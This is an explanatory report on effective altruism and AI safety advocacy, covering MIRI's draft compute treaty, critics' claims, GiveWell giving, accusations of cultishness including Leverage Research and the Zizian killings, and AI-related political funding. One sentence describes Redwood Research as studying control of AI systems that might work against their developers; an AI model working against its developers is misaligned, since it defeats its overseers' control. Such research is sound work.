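The most detailed plan for a halt comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25, so the limit is around a twentieth of what OpenAI used in 2022. The researchers set it so low because, as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing power can produce more capable models. People could continue using existing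 models.

Governments would track AI chips to check compliance. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost very roughly half a million dollars, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. This ban is probably the hardest part for a free country to accept, since it would restrict what scientists can study and publish. The authors concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty and that technical progress could make it less effective. Participating governments would also need to deal with countries that refused to join, the problem behind Yudkowsky's remarks about the use of force.

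PauseAI US also wants a treaty. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his podcast, Shapira describes the group's aim as pausing development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to proceed. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, told him she had moved from San Francisco to Washington because the group now spends less time protesting outside companies and more time helping voters talk to their representatives. Irreplaceable, a campaign that began in August 2026, wants AI paused and placed under public control, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*.

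### The common descriptions

Critics often describe all these groups the same way, but a description that fits MIRI may be quite wrong for Encode AI or GiveWell.

| Description | What most of the groups want | Where it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposes technology" | Advanced AI with safety rules, and in some cases a slower pace. | MIRI, PauseAI US and Irreplaceable want to halt or pause advanced AI, though not technology in general. |
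| "Wants to ban open models" | Rules for the most powerful models, whether or not the developer lets others download them. SB 53 bans neither kind. | MIRI's treaty would ban new open models above its training limit, along with closed ones. |
| "Wants world government" | National or state laws, sometimes with agreements between countries. | The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants one global body to control dangerous AI research. MIRI and PauseAI US want a treaty between states. |
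| "Cares only about AI" | Effective altruists also pay for global health and animal welfare. | MIRI, METR and PauseAI US work only on AI. |

The first description is wrong about most effective altruists. According to The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times, even leading effective altruists who want to slow AI down accept that it may be hugely beneficial.

The worry about open models has some basis, because a law could discourage their publication without mentioning them. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it, and the developer can't recall it. If the developer were strictly liable for whatever others did with the model, publishing it could be too risky for a small company. A safety group that wants to keep open models legal therefore has to say who pays when someone misuses one.

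The White House memo's word "globalist", which Yáñez-Richards also reports, blurs the difference between a treaty and a world government. A treaty like MIRI's would still be far more intrusive than most arms-control agreements, because computer chips have many more peaceful uses than nuclear warheads.

### Money for global health

The claim that effective altruists care only about AI is the easiest to check, because GiveWell publishes its totals. GiveWell (2019) reports, on a page updated in October 2026, that it has directed more than $3.5 billion to the programmes it recommends. It estimates that the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 will prevent over 430,000 deaths. Both totals are well above those in Singer's newsletter. Singer put the money at $2.6 billion in his Project Syndicate column.

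GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million in the twelve months to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. About 39% of the money it directed went to preventing and treating malaria, and $53 million went to urgent needs that foreign aid cuts had created. GiveWell expects the year's grants to save about 86,000 lives.

Coefficient Giving, which critics know mainly as a funder of AI safety, provided $100 million of what GiveWell raised that year. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced a larger sum for the following year, on top of more than $1 billion in earlier commitments. The same funder therefore pays for both AI safety and malaria prevention, whereas DataRepublican describes effective altruists as people who might spend a billion dollars on a future AI catastrophe "instead of stopping malaria in children".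 Critics can still object to its priorities, because money spent on AI research is not available for bed nets.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years. GiveWell's totals support this claim, but only if its donors count as part of the movement. Individual donors supplied 84% of the money GiveWell raised, and many of the more than 35,000 people who gave through it in 2025 may never have called themselves effective altruists.

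Robinson conceded that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But in AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, Singer called it "a complete mischaracterization" to say that the movement is all about AI safety, and said he didn't think AI safety was even the majority of it. Both men could be right if effective altruists talk mostly about AI but give mostly to the poor. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* allows for differences among its readers, recommending one list of candidates to those who care about AI safety and another to those who don't.

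### Elmore against the insiders

Some of the harshest attacks on Anthropic's staff come from inside the AI safety community. Elmore, who used to be active in EA and now keeps her distance from it, thinks nobody who is serious about safety can work at Anthropic. On Shapira's podcast she called Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, a "sellout". She called Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, "one of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever".

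Her main reason is that she thinks elected governments should deal with the danger, through diplomacy where necessary. She thinks many effective altruists and rationalists resist this because they want the danger to remain a technical problem for people like themselves. She also suspects that people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company will win the race and bring in a new world, which she calls "a coup of everyone on Earth". Sankar makes a similar complaint about a self-chosen few, although he wants AI to go faster and she wants it to stop.

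When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote that he didn't think the company or anyone else had an adequate plan for avoiding catastrophe. He joined because he thought he could do more good by helping to shape Claude's behaviour. People who make this choice usually reason that other companies will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better to have careful people working at the leading companies, with access to the newest models. Elmore responds by comparing AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and argues that people should stop it before discussing where it ought to go.

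They disagree partly about what would happen if Anthropic's careful employees left. If the company would build the same models without them, Carlsmith's choice to work there does little harm and might help. If their talent and reputation help the company move faster and hire more people, these employees are adding to the danger they fear. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, since nobody can see how the race would have gone without them.

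Elmore's claims about motive are weaker. Owning shares in a company gives a person a reason to want it to succeed, but doesn't show why they joined. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US who agrees with much of what Elmore says, writes that he pushes back when she psychoanalyses her opponents. She also targets people who don't work at an AI company, including Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Shapira himself. She accused Mowshowitz of practising "the definition of regulatory capture", the same charge Sacks makes against Anthropic.

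Other insiders make a less personal version of her complaint. Transformer cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's biggest mistakes. The main ones were overly theoretical arguments and "being too insular". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, thought the community had relied too much on fundraising and private deals and neglected its public image. Some campaigners now want to talk more about jobs and surveillance, which worry ordinary voters. The older fear, which Transformer considers mistaken, is that any resulting law would then address these subjects instead of extinction.

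### How effective altruists answered the attacks

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who is both an effective altruist and a conservative, wanted the movement to fight back. In an EA Forum discussion titled *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, he objected that Sacks had called Humans First, an AI safety group Miller belongs to, a "censorship power play". After the "Americanism" campaign, he called the situation the most serious public relations crisis in EA's history and complained of a "leadership vacuum". He asked whether the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving were asleep.

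Many people who replied urged calm. One pointed out that Wikipedia's article on effective altruism was getting far fewer readers than it had during the FTX collapse. Miller answered that the people now repeating Trump's attacks were unlikely to look EA up first. He was probably right that page views measure curiosity better than hostility. Others argued that responding to the attacks would only draw more of them, or that effective altruists could just keep doing good. CEA's media relations manager wrote that her team was taking the situation seriously, but gave no details of its plans. Another member estimated that CEA had spent only about 4% of its 2025 budget, or $0.8 million to $0.9 million, on marketing and communications.

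Participants in the discussion also disagreed about politics. One commenter called Trump's movement "basically the antithesis" of effective altruism, and another suspected that some EA leaders welcomed the attacks because they might attract young people on the left. Miller thought that would be a disaster, because EA had spent 15 years trying to stay nonpartisan and conservatives would be right to treat a left-wing activist movement as an enemy. He suggested talking to conservative commentators who knew little about EA and might change their minds.

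Singer did almost the opposite. His newsletter contrasts Trump's low approval rating with EA's majority support among people familiar with it, and ends with advice for the administration before the midterm elections. The comparison is unfair because nearly everyone has an opinion of the president, while the people who know what EA stands for are a small and probably sympathetic group. The newsletter may have cheered up effective altruists who already disliked Trump, but it was unlikely to persuade the conservatives Miller had in mind.

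Robinson avoided the partisan argument. He said effective altruists could explain their ideas better and pointed to the movement's work on global health. He can't speak for the whole movement, because CEA supports it but doesn't direct it.

Robinson has also criticised an organisation for hiring someone recently released from prison for FTX-related financial crimes into a role with influence over money and philanthropy. He wrote that people have to earn back the trust of a community they harmed, and that a recent fraud conviction would rule out a finance job at CEA.

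## Whether the movement is a cult

Whether "cult" is the right word depends on which people a critic is describing and how the critic defines it. Effective altruists such as Miller and Elmore criticise one another openly, which makes it hard to see them as members of a cult. However, several small groups that grew out of the rationalist community badly harmed their members, and investigators have linked one of those groups to six deaths.

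Some critics who call the movement a cult just mean that its ideas are ridiculous. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning American news site, makes the same complaint without using the word "cult". It calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", though it adds that their absurdity doesn't show AI is safe. Others mean that the movement resembles a religion. The most serious version of the charge is that the movement is a high-control group.

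### Prophecy, salvation and tithes

Andreessen mainly compares the movement to a religion. In his June 2023 essay he wrote that the AI risk movement had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", meaning a group that expects a sudden catastrophe to transform the world. He reminded readers that some Californian cults had ended in killings, but he gave no evidence that anyone had trouble leaving this one. Sankar and Michael make the same comparison with the phrases "doomsday cult" and "death-cult-like philosophies", respectively.

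The accusation has some truth to it. Many rationalists expect a superintelligence either to destroy humanity or to end disease and perhaps death. Effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income, as many Christians do. Since 2011 rationalists have held a "Secular Solstice" each December, with songs and speeches about humanity's future.

None of this shows that the beliefs are false or the group harmful. Many ordinary churches collect tithes and expect a day of judgement. Andreessen's own manifesto repeats "We believe" like a creed and ends with a list of "patron saints", but these features don't make it harmful.

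Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, makes a similar charge from the left. Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru coined the label "TESCREAL" for a set of ideas popular in Silicon Valley. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves
- extropianism, the hope of settling space and creating many kinds of "posthuman" minds
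- singularitarianism, the belief that people will soon build a superhuman intelligence
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism.

Torres calls this bundle "a new, secular religion" whose followers hope to build heaven themselves. Torres fears that people who expect paradise will think almost anything is justified to reach it.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything to do with AI, yet both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted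 them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Brennan also argues that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that repugnant thought experiments are normal in moral philosophy. Torres has found little evidence that anyone acted on the worst of them. Every social movement does much of what Torres objects to, such as raising money and advising people on how to talk to journalists.

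The reply is a good argument against the label. Torres and Gebru's grouping is also awkward for the tech right, because it puts Andreessen in the same bundle as the people he calls a cult. Brennan is less convincing on whether the ideas are harmless. Brennan is a rationalist and so has a stake in the answer, and a later essay by Brennan describes people who did act on strange theories, with terrible results.

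In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) goes beyond the religious comparison and calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". As part of the case, Torres likens its leaders to televangelists, who preach modesty and live in luxury. MacAskill told a television audience that he gave away half his income. According to a whistleblower whom Torres doesn't name, MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), paid about $18.5 million for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, and most of the movement's members learned of it only afterwards.

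The purchase of the house is fair evidence of extravagance and a lack of openness. It is weaker evidence of a cult, because televangelists live on their followers' gifts, whereas a grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the house. Members also complained loudly when they found out, and Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024.

### A test for control

The best-known criteria for a high-control group come from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In the 1950s he interviewed 40 people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China, many of them in prison. His 1961 book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* lists eight features of such a programme:

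1. **Milieu control**: the group controls what members read, hear and discuss.
2. **Mystical manipulation**: leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and claim to serve a higher purpose.
3. **Demand for purity**: members must strive for a perfection that nobody can reach.
4. **Confession**: members must reveal their faults, which gives the group power over them.
5. **Sacred science**: the doctrine is beyond question and claims scientific authority.
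6. **Loaded language**: stock phrases bring an argument to an end.
7. **Doctrine over person**: when a member's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the doctrine wins.
8. **Dispensing of existence**: the group decides whose lives count.

Lifton's list doesn't specify how many criteria a group must meet to count as a cult. Most armies, some monasteries and a few start-ups would meet several. The list also barely covers how hard it is to leave, because the prisoners Lifton studied couldn't leave. For a voluntary group, that difficulty matters a great deal, as does control of members' money and housing.

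Many scholars of new religions reject the idea of brainwashing that people often base on Lifton's work. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the British sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, which newspapers often accused of brainwashing recruits. She found that about nine in ten workshop attendees didn't join, and most who did left within a few years. Barker and her colleagues generally prefer the term "new religious movement" to "cult" and warn against relying only on people who left angry. Other sociologists, such as Benjamin Zablocki, replied that their colleagues had become too quick to dismiss former members' accounts.

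Both warnings apply here, because nearly everything outsiders know about the rationalist groups comes from former members and their friends.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. The group tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology, and in 2013 it organised the summit where Thiel spoke. Brennan's August 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes what happened, drawing on interviews with ten people associated with this and similar groups.

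Researchers at Leverage drew charts of their own minds and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to be honest and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if the feeling was only passing irritation. Some training sessions lasted six hours or more. The researchers came to think mental processes could pass between people through subconscious cues. At first they used "demons" as a metaphor for these processes, but many later took the occult seriously, and by the end factions were fighting each other with rituals.

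The original organisation broke up in 2019. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of her time there and of the psychological symptoms she had after leaving. Anders responded within days with a public letter of sympathy, and Leverage commissioned an inquiry.

The wider community had been suspicious much earlier. In 2018 an anonymous writer on the EA Forum questioned Leverage's secrecy and how little it had published. But Brennan reports that members had to defend their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them.

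### MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

A few days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor published her own about MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, where she had been a researcher, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and linked it to the atmosphere around her work. Colleagues kept research secret because they thought it might help someone build a dangerous AI, and they often talked about the end of the world. She compared her experience with Curzi's and said others in the same circles had also become psychotic.

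Her post drew hundreds of comments on LessWrong, including some from senior staff at both organisations. Scott Alexander argued that the psychotic episodes centred on the friends of a former MIRI president rather than on MIRI itself, but later softened that claim. The community responded quickly and in public, but mostly through an argument among people who knew one another, which couldn't establish whether psychosis was more common in the community than among other young adults under stress.

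Brennan distinguishes CFAR from Leverage. CFAR usually tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour, and it dropped those that didn't seem to help. But Brennan says CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy.

### Reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 *Time* published accounts from seven women who reported misconduct in effective altruism, ranging from harassment to assault. They said that powerful men, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, had drawn younger women into polyamorous relationships, and that others had excused this behavior. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported similar accusations about the Bay Area's rationalists a month later.

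CEA told *Time* that it had already banned some of the accused men from its events and that it was hard to tell how specific the problem was to effective altruism. Later that month a board member of Effective Ventures identified himself as one of the men in the article and resigned. A CEA employee who handled complaints had known about his conduct since 2021 and said she had made mistakes in dealing with it.

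Much the same had happened earlier with Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. CFAR had let him volunteer at its events. It banned him in 2018, after former partners publicly accused him, and then published an account of its mistakes.

In these cases, people with power over jobs and introductions abused it, and institutions acted late. Universities, churches and film studios have had similar scandals, so misconduct alone doesn't make effective altruism a cult. The charge is stronger if victims kept quiet because leaving would have meant losing their friends, home and career at once, and some of the women described something close to that.

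### The Zizians

The "Zizians", as outsiders call them, are a small group around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz. *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (WTOP News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes them as highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. LaSota rejects the name and denies leading a cult, according to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (WTOP News, 2026).

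| When and where | Who died | The criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | A member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | In early 2026 two members were awaiting trial over the attack |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder, which she denies |
| January 2025, California | Lind, the main witness to the 2022 attack | Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with murder |
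| January 2025, Vermont | The border agent David Maland and a member, Felix Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty |

Read's *the zizians and the rationalist death* implicates the group in "at least six murders", but the landlord shot one of the six, a member who died in 2022, and a border agent shot another, Bauckholt. Prosecutors might attribute the other four killings to the group. Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, written for a right-wing outlet, counts eight deaths, two more than the Associated Press.

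The prosecutions have moved slowly. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and that none had gone to trial. In Vermont, a lawyer for Youngblut wrote in July that there were reasons to doubt the officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September the judge held the first hearing in the case in more than a year, told the lawyers to agree on a schedule, and set the next hearing for 23 November (Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

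Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. At a hearing in Baltimore on 12 November 2026, she insisted on representing herself, though the judge told her it would be a big mistake (Moise 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). A separate Maryland case against LaSota, Zajko and a third member stopped in August, according to Ngo.

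Ngo traces the group to the Bay Area's rationalists and effective altruists and lists "AI doomerism" among its beliefs. LaSota did move in rationalist circles and attend CFAR events, but she had turned against those circles years before the deaths. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others for blockading a CFAR reunion in masks and robes, and the organisation shut her out. The victims, none of whom worked on AI, were a landlord, a couple estranged from their daughter, and an officer at a traffic stop.

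The British writer Ian Leslie notes in his newsletter that most rationalists are appalled by the group. Some also accept part of the blame. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, told NBC News in 2025 that in hindsight her organisation had created the conditions for a cult.

### How the groups measure up

Effective altruism as a whole meets few of Lifton's criteria, while the small groups meet many. The Berkeley rationalist scene is harder to judge because the people in it live so differently from one another.

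Leadership is the least clear difference between these groups. Effective altruism has famous thinkers and rich donors but nobody who can give members orders. Berkeley's rationalists owe their ideas to Yudkowsky, but Brennan says Yudkowsky has stayed out of community building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Black Lotus was closer to what Lifton meant by mystical manipulation. Its leader taught a system based partly on a role-playing game and supposedly understood it better than anyone else. When a follower objected to his conduct, he would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to persuade the objector. At Leverage, by contrast, Brennan's interviewees blamed no single person. One trainer who put colleagues through marathon sessions was losing sleep to panic attacks that her own sessions had caused.

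Police describe LaSota as the leader of the Zizians, but Snyder seems to have had little contact with her beyond reading her blog. If so, nobody controlled his surroundings, and "dangerous ideology" describes his involvement better than "cult" does.

Isolation is a clearer test. Most effective altruists have ordinary jobs and friends outside the movement. Some Berkeley rationalists live, work and date within a circle of a few hundred people, while others only attend occasional meetups. Leverage's researchers lived together, and the organisation handled their meals, transport and mail. Its research groups also kept secrets from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't check on the rest. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that people who became Zizians disappeared from the internet for months.

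In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of their movement, which a group that treats its doctrine as a sacred science wouldn't do. But in 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said colleagues had warned them that a critical paper could cost them funding, and in January 2023 about ten effective altruists published a long critique anonymously because they feared for their careers. Effective altruists evidently tolerate criticism of their ideas better than criticism that might annoy a funder.

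Both movements use a lot of jargon, but most of it doesn't shut down discussion. For example, asking for someone's "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, usually leads to an argument. "Infohazard", a word for information that is dangerous to share, is closer to what Lifton described because it gives people a reason not to discuss something. Taylor's complaint about secrecy at MIRI was partly about this.

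Of Lifton's criteria, effective altruism comes closest to meeting the demand for purity. Singer's principle can leave a conscientious person feeling that they should always have given more, though the 10% pledge eases that feeling. Confession occurs mostly in the small groups. People in or close to them described tense ten-hour conversations about such things as whether taking the last crisp had been a selfish signal. At Leverage, what members said about their own minds could override what they had felt the day before, which is close to Lifton's criterion of doctrine over person.

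Most effective altruists can leave the movement with almost no consequences. The pledge isn't legally binding, and members can withdraw from it. Elmore distanced herself from the movement and continued campaigning about AI. Torres has received death threats since becoming a critic, but Brennan condemns them and says no important thinker in these movements supports harassment.

Leaving the movement is harder for someone whose salary comes from an EA grant and whose housemates all work in AI safety. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that people had very different experiences of the same organisation, partly depending on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Some researchers who had relied on Leverage for work, therapy, housing and friends found themselves helpless afterwards.

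Lifton's last criterion, deciding whose lives count, fits only the Zizians. LaSota taught on a blog that each half of a person's brain could be good or not, and that truly good people were extremely rare. Critics fault effective altruism for nearly the opposite, counting the lives of strangers, future people and shrimp.

### Why such groups form

In December 2007, Yudkowsky published a short essay called *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, in which he argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He thought this could happen even if the cause had no hidden flaw, because people naturally favour insiders and punish doubters. He did not think that devotion to reason would protect a group. On this account, the useful question about a movement is how hard its members resist the drift.

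Brennan thinks that rationalist ideas also contribute. Yudkowsky's early writings seem to promise that readers can learn to think better and join a small elite who will save the world. This promise attracts some people who are lonely, ill or out of work and want an authority to remake them. The community also admires "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which can include breaking rules to reach a goal. Someone who has both traits and believes a bad theory may do something awful.

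According to Brennan, the Zizians believed that one should always escalate when threatened. Thesensible idea behind this is that nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back. But the policy deters only people who know about it and believe it, and a landlord or a border agent has no reason to know. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner workings is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

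Fear of AI can make matters worse. If humanity may soon die out, an ordinary career can seem pointless, and people who can't get a job in AI safety may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only results matter. One said that "something, something dead babies" could justify an awful lot. Black Lotus's leader persuaded some followers that he would achieve so much once he was no longer depressed that almost any sacrifice to cure him was worth making.

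This gives critics a better argument than the comparison with religion does. People who tell young idealists that the world is at stake should expect a few of them to act recklessly, and have some duty to prevent it. Brennan suggests teaching "ethical injunctions", rules that hold even when someone has a clever argument for breaking them, such as a rule against murder.

The beliefs alone don't make a group go wrong, though. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group home, also thought the future of the universe depended on them. Mike Blume arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program, and became less depressed. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Brennan finds that groups stayed healthy when they had practical work that could visibly succeed or fail, and went wrong when they mostly discussed one another's minds. Even within Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency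 did better than those that held long sessions on psychology.

There is also reason to doubt how much the ideas mattered. Many academics who study abusive groups think isolation, lost sleep and threats cause most of the harm, and that the beliefs mainly serve as excuses. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, but people who joined a movement because they love ideas may be inclined to blame ideas for what went wrong.

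### The missing comparison

Nobody has shown that rationalists or effective altruists form abusive groups more often than other people do. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups apparently did no harm. One interviewee thought rationalists were no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". To test this claim, a researcher would need to know how many groups rationalists have formed in all and find a comparable population, such as the Bay Area's start-ups, meditation centres or churches.

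The killings are hard to interpret without such figures. If the rationalist community has 10,000 members, which is only a guess, they would commit about two homicides in four years at the general American rate of about five or six a year per 100,000 people. Prosecutors might attribute four to the Zizians. That is a lot, since well-educated programmers surely kill less often than the average American. But all four involve one group of about a dozen people, which isn't enough to establish a rate for the rest of the community.

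The evidence about control has a similar gap. Curzi and Taylor chose to come forward, *Time* looked for women with complaints, and Brennan interviewed friends, former partners and acquaintances. Their accounts may be accurate but not typical. It would help to survey a random sample of people who have left effective altruism or the Berkeley scene about what they lost by leaving.

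## How much money and influence the movement has

Critics say effective altruists have used billionaires' money to buy too much influence over research, elections and the government. Readers can check much of this against grant records, election filings and officials' career histories.

### Sacks's billion dollars

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from effective altruists. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their funding to four donors: Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's first engineers. She says the four have given more than $1 billion, with by far the most coming from Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy,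 now Coefficient Giving.

She explained the sum in a post on X. Two summaries of public grant data had put the funding at $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, so she added it to each and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The total is plausible, but it mixes different kinds of money. Nearly all of the $665 million came from a single gift, a huge holding of a joke cryptocurrency that Buterin gave the institute in 2021. The other figures are for grants paid out, whereas the institute could keep Buterin's gift for years. If it passed some of the money to groups the summaries already covered, the total counts that money twice. Some of Bankman-Fried's money also went back to FTX's creditors.

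Sacks's description is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Roytburg reports that the billion dollars went to efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk, and Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories. A grant that pays a mathematician to study neural networks isn't propaganda, even if the donor hopes the results will worry people.

### Research and advocacy

Sacks's figure now looks too low for the movement's total spending. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. One funder thus plans to commit about as much in a year as Sacks attributed to the whole network over many years. But Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion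 across all its causes in 2025, so AI safety received at most about a third.

The largest grants Coefficient Giving describes pay for research. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years. None of these groups mainly lobbies. However, fieldbuilding includes training people who may later take policy jobs, and Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Its totals don't show how much it spends on policy.

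Tallinn's giving is easier to sort because his fund lists every grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million for about 90 projects. About $5.5 million of that, or 16%, is for seven groups that mainly campaign, lobby or go to court, including MIRI, Encode AI and the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls. Adding think tanks, forecasters, a journalism programme and groups that demonstrate AI's dangers to the public brings the figure to about $16.5 million, nearly half the total. The rest is mostly for technical research, biosecurity and training.

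The line between research and advocacy is blurry, so another person might sort the list differently. Tallinn openly supports restrictions. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits, liability laws, "veto committees" and off-switches for AI among his priorities.

The fund also shows how small the circle is. Tallinn relied on a dozen evaluators, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, and MIRI was due $1.6 million. Their panel recommended only $46,000 of that. Almost all of the rest came from a three-person panel that included Mowshowitz and was supposed to focus on freedom. This doesn't mean that anyone favoured a friend, but outside groups might reasonably doubt that they had the same chance. But the round also gave $777,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

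### The industry's money

Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants lighter regulation, launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's syndicated report *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* says the group announced commitments of $140 million and spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections.

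Brockman gave $25 million but backed out of a promised second gift of the same size after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again.

The donors also had other political interests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $116 million in contributions from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans, and $50 million from Brockman and his wife. Sacks launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so he was raising political money over AI while accusing his opponents of using their money to mislead people.

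The main group on the other side is Public First, a network of super PACs with a nonprofit arm, Public First Action. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election.

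The restriction matters less than it seems, because a nonprofit like Public First Action can't make elections its main activity. Each dollar it spends on public education therefore lets it spend more on elections, as long as other donors provide the election money. Anthropic's staff also gave directly. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a linked super PAC and that employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter.

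Ordinary lobbying gives the biggest companies another advantage. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. Those sums cover lobbying on all issues, which for Meta included privacy and child safety as well as AI.

| Who and for what | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors concerned with existential risk, all purposes | $1.1–1.5 billion | Several years | Weiss-Blatt |
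| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| The same | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| The same, expected | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Tallinn's fund, all purposes | $34.3 million | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, not for elections | $40 million | 2026 | Anthropic |
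| Public First, elections | Over $63 million | 2026 elections | NDTV Profit, using the group's figure |
| Leading the Future, elections | At least $54 million | 2026 elections | NDTV Profit |
| Brockman's second gift to Leading the Future, withdrawn | $25 million | 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, political gifts of all kinds | $116 million | 2026 elections | Miller and colleagues |
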